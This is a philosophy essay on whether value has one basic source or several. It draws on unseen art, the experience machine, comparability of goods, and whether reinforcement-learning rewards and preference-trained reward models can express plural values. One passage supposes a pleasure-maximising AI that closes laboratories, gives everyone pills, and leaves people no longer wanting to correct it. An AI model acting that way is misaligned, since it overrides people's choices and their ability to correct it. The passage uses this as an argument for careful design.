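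Later studies found that people think of artworks somewhat as they think of persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024) describes one in which somebody copies an object and destroys the original. People were unwilling to call the copy the same object when the experimenters had labelled the original an artwork, but more willing when they had labelled it a tool. In another study, people preferred an original painting to its copy partly because the original seemed alive. One participant, quoted in Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*, said that the artist had "poured his heart and soul into" the original.

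These results suggest that when people call the burned painting good, they may be thinking of what the painter did as well as what viewers could have felt. That fits the achievement account better than it fits hedonism. But the results also suggest another debunking argument. If people half believe that part of the painter survives in her canvas, their regret at the fire may be a kind of mourning for her, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence about beauty.

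*The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that even if people value the artist's touch because of magical thinking, that thinking doesn't clearly lead them to misjudge art. That seems right, since it might draw their attention to the painter's achievement, which could be a good reason to value the canvas. Newman says his results concern what people think makes originals valuable, not what does. The participants also knew about the objects they were judging and could imagine owning or seeing them, so the studies don't show whether an original would matter if nobody knew it existed.

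### The experience machine

The most famous test of whether anything besides experience matters is about people rather than paintings. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, while you floated in a tank and believed it was all real. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, and philosophers have often taken this to refute hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasant experience makes a life go well.

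Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were just attached to the lives they already had, so he reversed the story. His participants imagined learning that their lives so far had been inside such a machine, and chose whether to leave it. Different groups heard different things about the real life that awaited them. The percentages for the reversed cases come from The Chronicle of Higher Education. For Nozick's own version, which De Brigard didn't test, we have a survey of first-year students by Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*

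| Case | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's version | 84 per cent (66 of 79) |
| Reversed, nothing said about real life | 54 per cent |
| Reversed, real life is in a maximum-security prison | 13 per cent (3 of 24) |
| Reversed, real life is as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50 per cent |

Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, best explains why people usually refuse to plug in to the experience machine. He also tried to remove the bias by asking students to judge for a stranger called Boris. In an earlier round of his survey, 60 per cent (75 of 124) thought Boris should connect when the story also neutralised the pull of his present life, compared with 48 per cent (45 of 93) when it didn't. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical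 significance. Weijers concludes that his least biased version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only a person's experiences determine how well her life goes.

These groups were small and made up entirely of students. Basil Smith put a similar reversed case to a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent of De Brigard's students in the matching version. But Smith doubts that the preference is irrational. *Experience machine experiments* reports his suggestion that people may want to keep their existing relationships, which is sensible. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) mentions dislike of risk as another influence.

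The reversed cases don't support hedonism much either. A woman can value reality and still not want it enough to live in a prison. And if only pleasure mattered to people, one would expect nearly everyone to leave for Monaco, but half declined. Attachment to the familiar seems to have weakened the appeal of both luxury and reality.

Nozick's case is also about what is good *for* someone, while the canvas may have been good for nobody. Someone could accept that a life in the machine is as good as any other and still think that a world with real paintings in it is better. But we can still use De Brigard's method by replacing the fire that destroys an unseen masterpiece with a switch that would create one in a sealed vault, with no effort or expense and without anyone ever knowing. If people mind the fire but don't care about the switch, they may be objecting to the loss of something that already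 exists, not judging that unseen art has value. G. A. Cohen would call this a reasonable attitude to valuable things, not a bias. It would still be a problem for Moore, who thought we ought to *produce* the beautiful world.

Some philosophers reply to such surveys that trained philosophers judge these cases better than students do, which is roughly what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the expertise objection. This helps little with the unseen masterpiece, because Moore and Ross were both trained philosophers and disagreed about the value of unseen beauty.

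### Is beauty a matter of opinion?

When people say that the burned painting was good, they might mean only that they would have liked it. Florian Cova and Nicolas Pain gave 60 French undergraduates short stories in which two people disagreed about a fact, such as who wrote a certain novel, about whether a food tasted good, or about whether a painting, song or landscape was beautiful. Most students said that one person was right about the fact. Most treated beauty like the taste of food, saying that neither person was right or wrong and that everyone was entitled to an opinion.

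*De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019) extended this research to over 2,000 people in 19 countries. The answers varied considerably between countries, but most people again didn't treat their own judgements of beauty as correct for everyone.

Nick Zangwill objects that a person can say something true without being right, as when she guesses correctly that it is raining. Cova then asked who had said something *true* in a disagreement about beauty, instead of who was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 40 per cent said only one person had, and 39 per cent said both had. When the disagreement was about whether something was steel, 71 per cent said only one had. Filippo Contesi and colleagues add that people who say beauty is a matter of opinion still argue about films as if somebody were right. Andow (2022) found that people accept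 that someone can be mistaken about beauty, though perhaps only relative to the circumstances in which that person judges.

So common sense may not treat the greatness of the canvas as a plain fact. But this matters less to the objection than it may seem, because, as Sidgwick saw, one standard of beauty could hold for everyone even if beauty needed an audience. Conversely, someone can think that beauty depends on taste and also think that, by his own taste, the canvas was beautiful before anyone saw it and would have been even if nobody ever had. A survey could therefore find that everybody treated beauty as objective and still leave the value of the canvas undecided.

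Studies of familiarity are more relevant to the argument from habit. James Cutting found that merely showing people Impressionist paintings made them like those paintings more, which might suggest that people admire famous works because they keep seeing them. But when Aaron Meskin and colleagues repeatedly showed people paintings by Thomas Kinkade, whose work the researchers and many critics consider bad, people liked them less. Liking for John Everett Millais's paintings, which the researchers consider good, seemed to rise, but the change was not statistically significant. So repeated viewing doesn't simply make people like whatever they see. Bence Nanay points out that the experiments show a change in liking only for the particular pictures people have seen, not for others of the same kind. Nobody has seen the burned canvas, so this kind of familiarity can't explain why readers admire it.

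### Can experiments tell us what is valuable?

Dorsch thinks that findings like these matter little to aesthetics, because they are evidence of what people value, not of what is valuable. He compares beauty with colour. We can work out a surface's colour fairly exactly by measuring how it reflects light, but we can't work out a drawing's beauty from measurements in the same way. Even if beauty always went along with some measurable feature, we would still have to judge whether the drawing was beautiful *because* of that feature, by looking at it and considering the reasons for admiring it.

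He accepts that experiments can reveal bad influences on judgment. For instance, people tend to like a wine more if they believe it is expensive. But nobody concludes from this that price is part of what makes a wine good, and he thinks it shows only that it is hard to judge well.

He is surely right that a survey couldn't show that the canvas was good. Even if 95 people in 100 said it was, a hedonist could say they were mistaken. But the lost-artwork objection relies on that judgement as evidence. If a philosopher asks us to give up a theory because what it implies about the canvas seems wrong, we can fairly ask why it seems wrong, and psychologists may know more about that than she does.

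Dorsch's remedy for bad influences also works less well here. A wine critic who worries that the price has swayed him can taste the wine again without seeing the label, or ask others what they noticed in it. We can't look again at a canvas that exists only in a story. We can reconsider the reasons for calling it good, but philosophers have done so for over a century without agreeing. Knowing what sways our judgement is therefore more useful here than in ordinary criticism.

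We can't tell from experiments alone which influences make an intuition less trustworthy, though. We can discount the belief that dahlias feel pain because we know on other grounds that they almost certainly don't. If experiments showed that people call the canvas good because they admire what the painter did, a hedonist would say that admiration had misled them, while a defender of the achievement account would say that they had noticed what makes it good.

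A study could still settle some narrower questions. Experimenters could tell one group only that the burned painting was as good as a Chardin, and show another group a picture of it. If only the second group minded the fire, that would support the suspicion about imagination. They could also vary whether anyone might have found the canvas, and ask the same people about the castaway's last minute in the sun. If firmer stipulations weakened both judgements equally, the hedonist would have no special reason to distrust the one about the painting.

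## One kind of good or several

Suppose the judgement about the burned canvas passes all these tests, and the painting really was good although it did nothing for anyone. Value pluralism may well be true, but we need several more steps to conclude from this case that pleasure isn't the only basic good and that beauty or achievement must be another.

### Counting the basic goods

Almost everyone accepts that many different things are good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out. A monist can agree that friendships, proofs and warm baths are all good, provided a single good explains the value of all the others. Blum (2023), in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, makes this more precise using grounding, a form of non-causal explanation. For example, a glass is fragile in virtue of its molecular structure, so that structure grounds its fragility. Blum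 calls a value fundamental if no other value grounds it. Monists think there is exactly one fundamental value, and pluralists think there are at least two.

A hedonist explains a picture's beauty by another value, the pleasure it gives. A pluralist who counts beauty as basic may explain it by the picture's shapes and colours, but not by any further value. Lin (2015), in *Monism and pluralism*, distinguishes monism from pluralism in much the same way for the things that are good for a person. A monist thinks that whenever two things are basically good for you, the same explanation accounts for both, and a pluralist denies this.

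It can be hard to tell whether someone is a monist or a pluralist. A theory that recognises only well-being looks monist, but "well-being" may just be a name for a group of goods, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies Moore as a monist at the most basic level, because he thought that all good things share one simple property, goodness. But he also thought that many different things have this property, and he didn't look for one feature that makes them all good. The lost-artwork case is about which things are good and why, so it makes more sense here to count the features that make things good, which makes Moore a pluralist.

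### From the canvas to pluralism

A monist who thinks that beauty is the only basic good can count the destruction of an unseen masterpiece as a loss of beauty. But her view seems to imply that a toothache is bad only if it is ugly or stops someone from making something beautiful. She would also have to show that the beauty of a theorem, a face and a fugue is a single good rather than three goods with the same name.

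Ross defends pluralism without appealing to unseen art. In *The Right and the Good* he lists four things as good in themselves: virtue, pleasure, knowledge, and the distribution of pleasure and pain according to what people deserve. He argues for them by comparing imaginary worlds that differ in one respect. If two worlds contain the same amount of pleasure, but people are virtuous in one and vicious in the other, he thinks the first is better, so pleasure can't be the only good. If the worlds are equal in virtue and pleasure, but people in one understand far more about the universe, he thinks that one is better. He also thinks that, for the same totals of virtue and pleasure, it is better for the good to be happy and the wicked unhappy than the other way round.

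We could use the same test on beauty by comparing two worlds that are equal in all four goods, where only one world contains a magnificent painting that nobody ever sees. Ross would call the worlds equally good, because he thinks beauty is only a power to produce enjoyment. Someone who disagrees with him about the painting can still accept all his other comparisons, which already lead to pluralism.

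To get to pluralism from the canvas, we need something like this:

1. The canvas was good although it benefited nobody.
2. It was good outright, and not only good of its kind.
3. It was good for its own sake, and not for the sake of anything it could have led to.
4. Whatever made it good for its own sake, such as its beauty or the painter's achievement, doesn't owe its value to any other good.
5. Something else is good for its own sake, for a different reason.
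6. So there are at least two basic goods.

The story of the fire supports only the first premise. A follower of Geach will reject the second, and a hedonist who values the canvas for the pleasure it could have given will reject the third. The fifth is the easiest to accept. The castaway who enjoyed the sun on his face for a minute before he died achieved nothing, and his pleasure wasn't beautiful, but most people will agree that it was good.

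The fourth premise is harder. A monist might say that the canvas was good because it was excellent, and that excellence is the one basic good, found also in virtue and knowledge. This view is more attractive than the monism about beauty. But the castaway's minute in the sun doesn't seem excellent in the same sense, and if we stretch the word to cover it, "excellence" may be another name for a group of goods.

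The case might still be evidence for pluralism without proving it. If the canvas was good for its own sake, then hedonism, the best-known form of monism, is false. But whether this makes pluralism more probable depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Suppose she gives hedonism a probability of 40 per cent, a monism of beauty or excellence 10 per cent, a pluralism that includes unseen art 25 per cent, and a pluralism like Ross's, which excludes it, 25 per cent. If she becomes certain that the canvas was good for its own sake, she has to give up hedonism and Ross's view, and the probability of pluralism rises from 50 per cent to 25/35, or about 71 per cent. If she had started with 5 per cent for the pluralism that includes unseen art and 45 per cent for Ross's kind, it would have fallen from 50 per cent to 33 per cent.

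### Regret after the right choice

One argument for pluralism that doesn't depend on unseen art is about regret. Blum describes a mayor who rightly decides to build a highway through a forest to relieve congestion, but regrets the loss of the forest. Michael Stocker thinks monists can't make sense of her regret. If there is only one good, the better option contains more of it, and the worse option has nothing the better one lacks. She would be like someone who takes a twenty-pound note and regrets not having taken a ten. Stocker thinks her regret is rational because the forest was good in a way the highway isn't, so the highway doesn't make up for its loss.

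Hurka (1996) replies that the lesser good only has to be a different instance of a good, not a different kind. Suppose you can give five units of pleasure to Ann or ten to Ben, and you rightly choose Ben. You can still regret that Ann got nothing, even though pleasure is the only good involved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether this is the right sort of regret. If only pleasure matters, it makes no moral difference that the five units would have been Ann's, so you may feel sorry for her, but nothing of moral value is missing. Blum adds that you can regret being unable to please both of them without regretting your choice. A reply defending Stocker's book in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service accepts that regret can be rational in such a case, but only if more than one value is involved after all.

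These replies assume that a hedonist cares only about the total. But she can say that pleasure is good because of what it is like for the person who has it, so Ben's pleasure does not compensate Ann. If a lifeboat can reach either five people or one, the crew should save the five. It would be monstrous not to regret the death of the one left behind, yet nobody concludes that his life was a different kind of good from theirs. Hooker (1996) thinks Hurka has shown conclusively that rational regret doesn't entail pluralism, and this seems right. Hurka may not have wanted to rescue monism. Blum lists him among its defenders, but a commentator in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service calls him a moderate pluralist.

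Regret also can't show that beauty in particular is a basic good. Suppose a firefighter saves a child and leaves behind a great painting that nobody would ever have seen. If she regrets losing the painting, Stocker can explain why. A hedonist will say her regret is a mistake, as it would be if she regretted losing a blank canvas. We would have to know whether the painting was good for its own sake before we could decide between them.

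Stocker himself rejects a similar argument, that only pluralists can explain why people knowingly choose the worse of two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an option can attract someone without her valuing it more. A hedonist may know that a party would be more pleasant and still stay home with a peculiar old map.

### Love, admiration and political conflict

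Elizabeth Anderson argues for pluralism on the grounds that people value things in different ways. Parents don't love an "aggregate child collective", and they would be horrified by the idea of sacrificing one child for the greater gain of the others. Christine Swanton similarly points out that we respect some things and love or protect others. She thinks a monist can explain these differences only by saying that some things have more of the one value than others. That explanation seems wrong, since love isn't just a stronger form of admiration.

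A monist could answer that people can do different things with a child and a painting. They can comfort a child and hang a painting on the wall, so we should expect them to treat the two differently even if both mattered only for the pleasure they bring. This explains much of the variety. It explains love less convincingly, because it treats loving a child as a good way to produce pleasure, while parents think the child deserves to be loved. But Anderson's example is strongest as an argument against adding up the value of different children. Like the lifeboat, it suggests that individuals matter separately, which is a different claim from saying that there are several *kinds* of good.

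Isaiah Berlin's political argument was that liberty and equality are both basic goods, that they conflict, and that no further good can decide between them. According to Blum, Berlin's early view was that we can't resolve such conflicts rationally and have to end them by following our own preferences. Berlin thought this was tragic, but also that it explains why people value freedom of choice so highly. He regarded the hope of solving all such conflicts as typical of totalitarian thinking.

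Blum objects that legislatures weigh liberty against equality all the time, for example in economic policy, and that members would have no reason to argue about these choices if all of them were arbitrary. Extreme cases support the objection. Someone who voted to abolish elections to reduce inequality by a tiny amount would be making a mistake, whatever she preferred. So Berlin may be right that the goods conflict and that some conflicts have no solution, but many do have one.

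### Simplicity and the rate of exchange

Monists often say that their theory is simpler and explains more. A pluralist who counts beauty, knowledge and pleasure as basic goods seems to need a reason for including each one. A hedonist can say that beauty and knowledge are good because they give people pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Marino replies that an explanation with fewer principles isn't better if it leaves out values that really exist. The hedonist also has to accept something as good without explaining why. If she can do this for pleasure, it isn't obvious that a pluralist can't do it for all three goods.

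Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, mentions another possible problem for pluralism. If several unlike things are basically good, it is harder to identify goodness with any single property describable without evaluative words. But that is a reason to prefer monism only for people who hoped to find such a property.

The monist's other complaint is more practical. Suppose a council can pay for either a pain clinic or the restoration of a fresco. A pluralist who counts both beauty and relief from pain as basic has to say how much of one is worth how much of the other. If she has a principle for setting this rate, the monist will say it must appeal to some deeper good that both projects serve. If she has no principle, her rate seems arbitrary. Bernard Williams called the assumption behind this argument "utterly baseless". People weigh the look of a building against its cost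 without treating beauty and money as examples of some third thing.

Some pluralists say that a person with practical wisdom can just see which option is better. This is somewhat plausible, since an experienced doctor can often judge a case well without being able to state a rule. But it doesn't explain what the wise person sees.

Ruth Chang gives a fuller answer. She thinks every comparison between basic goods relies on a "covering value", a more comprehensive value to which the goods contribute, even if we have no name for it. Suppose a philosophy department has to choose between a highly original candidate who knows little history and an unoriginal one who knows slightly more. It should choose the first, because she has more philosophical talent. Chang calls philosophical talent the covering value in this choice, since originality and historical sensitivity both contribute to it.

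Blum uses grounding to explain why the covering value is not the basic good, and so why Chang is not a monist. A person is talented partly in virtue of being original, but nobody is original in virtue of being talented. So talent, the covering value here, is less basic than the qualities we use it to compare.

That seems a good defence against the charge of monism, but it does little to settle how much of one value is worth a given amount of another. We know roughly how originality and learning contribute to philosophical talent because philosophical talent is a familiar idea. The council has no equally familiar idea of how a clinic and a fresco contribute to a good city, and its members will find the covering value even harder to apply if it has no name.

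Still, hedonists have a similar problem. They have to say how many minutes of mild contentment are worth a minute of ecstasy, and how much pleasure makes up for an hour of toothache. Perhaps they can answer from experience, but then they are relying on judgement too.

Blum's "moderate" monists make such differences part of their theory. They follow Mill in distinguishing higher from lower pleasures, and say that pleasure is the only basic good but that its quality matters as well as its quantity. Five units of pleasure from a lifetime's achievement may then count for more than five units of pleasure from ice cream. Blum compares these kinds of pleasure to species of a single genus. Just as a square is a rectangle with equal sides, an ice-cream pleasure is a pleasure with a particular feel. The mayor can regret her choice because she has given up one quality of pleasure for another.

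Blum concludes that moderate monism and moderate pluralism, the kind with covering values, are the strongest positions, and that the debate between them is unsettled. Pluralists may still have the stronger case, because it is a stretch to say that a selfless act and our knowledge of the universe differ in value only in the way two kinds of pleasure do.

Moderate monism also seems unstable. If two experiences are equally pleasant, but one is better because of another feature, that feature looks like a second good. Blum suggests that the nature of pleasure might explain why some pleasures count for more, perhaps because pleasure is connected to a balanced life. On this view, after several evenings reading Kant, it is better to open some wine. But balance may itself be something that makes a life good. Hedden and Muñoz make this point about a similar example of Chang's, in which extra pleasure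 does not improve a life because it upsets the balance.

### One scale, two goods

Part of the worry about weighing comes from the idea that if we can put everything on one scale, there must be only one good. Let *p* be the amount of pleasure in an outcome and *b* the amount of beauty. Suppose the value of the outcome is

V = p + wb,

where *w* is the number of units of pleasure that one unit of beauty is worth. If *w* is 3, an outcome with 10 units of pleasure and no beauty scores 10, and an outcome with 2 units of pleasure and 3 of beauty scores 11, so the second is better. The formula ranks every outcome by a single number, but it still contains two goods. V isn't a third good, just as a decathlete's total isn't an eleventh event.

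James Griffin likewise held that we can have a "super-scale" without a "super-value". His own scale measured how much things are worth to a person's life, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether that worth is itself a super-value.

A hedonist could use the same formula. Suppose each unit of beauty normally gives people three units of pleasure, and *p* counts only pleasure from other sources. She will then also rank outcomes by p + 3b. So we can't tell from the formula how many goods someone believes in. We have to ask why they give beauty that weight, or consider a case in which beauty pleases nobody. If the burned canvas had 3 units of beauty and gave no pleasure, a pluralist who counts beauty as basic will say it added 9 to the value of the world, and the hedonist will say it added nothing.

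Some rankings don't fit any such formula. Suppose someone thinks the more beautiful outcome is always better, however small the difference, and uses pleasure only to break ties. Dictionaries order words this way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Similarly, Ross thought that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue.

This rule tells us how any two outcomes compare. But a result due to the economist Gérard Debreu shows that if beauty and pleasure can each take any real number as a value, we can't represent the ranking by giving each outcome a single real number. The proof is short:

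1. For each amount of beauty, take one outcome with no pleasure and another with one unit of pleasure. The second is better, so it needs a higher number, and there is a gap between the two numbers.
2. If one amount of beauty is greater than another, even by a billionth, both outcomes with more beauty must have higher numbers than both outcomes with less. So the gaps for different amounts of beauty never overlap.
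3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. So every amount of beauty would have a fraction of its own.
4. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

The result depends on how finely we measure beauty. If beauty (b) comes only in whole-number grades and pleasure (p) is never negative, the score b + p/(1 + p) gives the right ranking. The pleasure term is always less than 1, so no amount of pleasure can make up for a lost grade of beauty.

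Strict priority of beauty over pleasure is hard to believe when the differences are tiny, because we would have to give up any amount of pleasure to make a sunset very slightly more beautiful. But the example still shows that someone can rank all outcomes consistently without trying to increase any single quantity. It doesn't show that there are several goods, since on one reading Mill gave higher pleasures a similar priority over lower ones while still thinking that only pleasure is good.

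Monists can also explain some apparent priorities by saying that each additional amount of a thing benefits people less. The tenth doughnut usually gives less pleasure than the first, though the tenth Johnny Cash song may not. Griffin thought this couldn't be the whole explanation, because a well-informed person may want a certain amount of one thing more than any amount of another, even if they would never tire of the other.

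### When neither option is better

Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness*, claims that epistemic, ethical and aesthetic value are incommensurable, and that it is meaningless to ask whether some amount of one is more valuable overall than some amount of another. This seems too strong. Chang distinguishes incommensurability, the lack of a common unit for precise comparison, from incomparability, where no relation such as "better than" holds. We may have no common unit for beauty and relief from pain, and still be sure that sparing a thousand people a year of agony is worth more than making a doorknob slightly prettier.

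The small-improvement argument is a better reason to think that some things are incomparable. Suppose a museum can buy a great still life or a great bronze, and the most careful judges find neither better. To test whether the two are equally good, suppose the painter made a second, slightly better version of the still life. If the first version were as good as the bronze, the second would be better than the bronze, but the judges don't think it is. So the first version and the bronze weren't equally good, and since neither was better, they seem to be incomparable.

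Chang agrees that neither work is better and that they aren't equal, but she thinks they may still be comparable. Besides better, worse and equal, she proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". She asks us to compare Mozart with an obviously bad painter, who is clearly the worse artist, and then to imagine slightly better painters until we reach Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that any one of these small improvements makes a painter incomparable with Mozart. So Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too, and if neither is better and they aren't equal, they are on a par.

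We should be cautious about this argument because it resembles the one that removing a single grain never stops a heap from being a heap, which would prove that one grain is a heap. The judges in the museum might also not know which work is better, or "better" might be too vague to give an answer. Either possibility would undermine both Chang's argument and the small-improvement argument, since both assume that neither work is in fact better.

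The museum may not need to know which of these views is right, because on all of them it can reasonably buy either work. Joseph Raz thinks that reasons often only make options eligible, and that we then just choose. That is fine for a banana and a pear, or a still life and a bronze, but it is less comforting when the choice is between a pain clinic and a fresco. The museum should at least remember its past choices. If it exchanged the better still life for the bronze, and then the bronze for the first version, it would end up with a worse picture than it started with, even though each exchange would look acceptable.

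None of this settles how many basic goods there are. The still life and the bronze might be hard to rank even if only beauty mattered, because they are beautiful in such different ways. And a pluralist who accepts the formula p + wb thinks any two outcomes are comparable.

### Evaluations that don't add up

In *Beautiful, Troubling Art*, White argues that we often shouldn't look for an overall verdict on a work of art. Toni Morrison wrote that she read *Huckleberry Finn* with alarm as well as great pleasure, and called it an "amazing, troubling book". White doesn't take her to mean that the book is less amazing because it is troubling, or that the two features combine into a single score, such as seven out of ten.

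White contrasts this with deciding what to do. Aisha, a literature teacher, can describe the imagery of the *Odyssey*, its plot and its mistakes about how to live, and reasonably refuse to give it a score. But when she decides whether to put it on her syllabus, a list of reasons for and against isn't enough, because she has to include it or leave it out. She needs to decide which of two plays has more in its favour only if there isn't room for both. According to White, readers usually don't have to make that kind of choice, because they can feel pleasure and alarm at the same time. The exception is when one feature undermines another, as when a film's charm depends on our not noticing how cruel it is.

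White defends a modest claim and an extreme one. The modest claim, that nothing is wrong with leaving an evaluation like Morrison's as it stands, is easy to accept. The extreme claim is that an overall verdict on a work is defective in the way that rating a friend's character an eight would be. This is harder to accept, because people do ask which of two novels is better, and the question often has an answer.

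White thinks we can answer it without totals. Zagat's restaurant guides gave separate scores for food, decor and service, and readers could compare restaurants without adding them up. This works well when one restaurant is much better on food and only slightly worse on decor and service. But if we could compare every restaurant in a city with every other, and our comparisons were consistent, we could number them all from worst to best. White can accept these numbers if we treat them as a thin summary of a restaurant's merits and not as a measure of its real value.

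If White is right, we should be more careful about how we judge the burned canvas. It is described in the story as being as good as anything in the museums, which is an overall verdict. We could say instead that its colour was superb, its figures were stiff and its subject was cruel, and ask which of these features mattered even though nobody saw them. Perhaps the stiffness was a fault whether or not anyone saw it, while the cruelty would have been a fault only if it had affected somebody. But someone who has to choose between saving this canvas and another still needs to compare them, even if she would rather not score either.

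## Specifying or learning a single criterion of value for AI

A person can choose between two paintings without scoring either. AI developers usually prefer scores, because a program can rank any set of options once each has a score. Whether this is a sensible way to build a system that acts for people depends partly on what the scores represent.

A designer who tells an AI system to promote only one good, such as pleasure, would build value monism into it. She might instead give it a scalar objective, a single number by which it ranks all outcomes. That number can be a weighted sum of pleasure, beauty and anything else she cares about, so a pluralist can accept a scalar objective while denying that there is only one good.

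### The pill that feels like discovery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* that value can't be reduced to a single good. The futurist Greg Stock once told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible, but said he would make sure never to take them. He cares about making discoveries as well as how it feels to make them.

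He admits that happiness plays some part in most of our decisions. But it is much harder to show that happiness is all we value, because we would have to show that it is the only result of our actions we care about. If he gets a headache while writing and takes an ibuprofen, he will feel less pain, but his main reason for taking it may have been to finish the essay.

A hedonist can reply that his refusal shows what he wants, not what would be good for him. A man terrified of dentists may refuse treatment all his life and be worse off for it. Perhaps people want real discoveries only because there used to be no other way to get the feeling of making one.

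This is a fair reply to an argument about well-being, but an AI designer has to be more careful. A hedonist who is wrong will take a few pills herself, whereas a powerful system built to maximise pleasure might close the laboratories and give everyone the pills, and people might then not want to correct the mistake. If hedonism is right, a system that keeps the laboratories open wastes a great deal of happiness, but people could still change their minds later.

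Yudkowsky's list of goods doesn't include the burned canvas. He says he would not value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. As far as he can tell, everything he values involves people and their experiences somewhere. He therefore agrees with Ross about unseen beauty, even though he rejects hedonism.

The *Complexity of value* thesis states the worry about simple goals more exactly. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake. According to the thesis, these things don't reduce to one another, and nobody could encode the whole list in a page of Python. Its defenders admit that they can't establish this without first settling some questions in metaethics. Their main evidence is that the list has more than one item, and that many items seem to have no simple definition that would separate valuable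 cases from worthless ones.

Complexity is not the same as pluralism, though. A program that counts red cubes and blue spheres has two basic goals but needs only a few lines of code. Pleasure might be the only basic good and still take thousands of pages to define in terms of brain activity. If so, a hedonist programmer would have as much trouble specifying value as anyone else, and might do better to let the system learn from people what pleases them.

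### What one number can express

In reinforcement learning, a system receives numerical rewards and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in the field, proposed that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of such a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories, meaning sequences of what the system observes and does, and among lotteries over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest event can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

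1. Completeness: given any two options, one is at least as good as the other. They may be equally good, but not incomparable.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a lottery between A and C is at least as good as a lottery between B and C with the same odds.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
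5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor, γ, that depends only on that event.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when we can give each outcome a number and rank lotteries by their expected number. The fifth allows the system to add up the value of a history one event at a time:

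u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here u(t, h) is the value of a history that starts with event *t* and continues with *h*, r(t) is the reward for *t*, and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is the weight on the rest of the history.

The fifth condition can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose a robot frames the pictures in two rooms for an owner who is happy with gold in both rooms or black in both, but not with one of each. The robot's reward in each room depends only on that room and its frames. For matching rooms to earn more in total, gold would have to earn more than black in the second room when the first room is gold, and less when the first room is black. No reward can do both, because the reward for the second room doesn't depend on the first. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks that no reward of this kind can express.

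The owner can solve the problem by letting the robot remember what it did in the first room and basing the reward on that as well. Her difficulty was that the value of the frames depended on the combination, as in Moore's organic unities. She would have the same difficulty if she cared only about beauty.

The completeness condition should worry pluralists most. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that rewards cannot encode goals that allow for incomparability or incommensurability. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that experiments have found people with incomplete preferences, so utility functions can at best approximate what people want.

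A pluralist who sets a rate of exchange between beauty and pleasure can use a single number, but one who thinks that some options are incomparable can't. A scalar objective has to rank such options or call them equal, and if it calls them equal, any small improvement to one of them breaks the tie. That may do little harm when a museum chooses between a still life and a bronze, but it is more worrying if a council uses the system to choose between a pain clinic and a fresco, and the fresco wins because its blue is slightly brighter.

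Some later work gives up continuity instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe option. Suppose a museum fire is such an outcome for a robot that restores paintings. A lottery between a superb restoration and a fire is then worse than a mediocre restoration if there is any chance of fire and better if there is none, so no probability makes the two equally good. The robot needs two numbers, one for safety and one for the quality of its work, and it compares options on quality only when they tie on safety.

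This is the dictionary rule for beauty and pleasure, with safety in place of beauty. A robot that followed it strictly might never pick up a brush. The rule doesn't help with incomparability either, since Shakerinava and colleagues keep completeness.

Having many goals isn't an obstacle in itself, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out, because a fixed rule can combine them into one number. Minimum standards are harder to express. Suppose a museum requires an expected beauty of at least 5 from its next purchase and, subject to that, wants as much pleasure for its visitors as possible. It can choose among these pictures:

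| Option | Expected beauty | Expected pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 4 | 10 |
| Picture B | 5 | 0 |
| Picture C | 6 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 5 |
| Coin toss between B and C | 5.5 | 0 |

The museum prefers B to A, because A isn't beautiful enough. But it prefers the toss between A and C to the toss between B and C, because both tosses meet the standard and only the first offers any pleasure. This violates independence, so no scalar reward fits these preferences. The museum could avoid the reversal by deducting a fixed penalty whenever the picture it actually gets falls below 5. That would be a slightly different goal, but perhaps one that suits the museum just as well.

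Even when a single number does fit, we should be careful about what we infer from it. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards with the words of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two scales with different numbers can express the same preferences. They also note that the theorem by Bowling and colleagues depends on one of several ways to compare strategies. This method counts a strategy as better if its results eventually become and stay better, however long that takes. Someone with only a few years to live might reasonably compare strategies differently.

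### Learning the number from people's choices

It is hard to write down a reward for being helpful or beautiful. Developers therefore often show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a "reward model" to predict the choices. The model gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula for the probability that a rater chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

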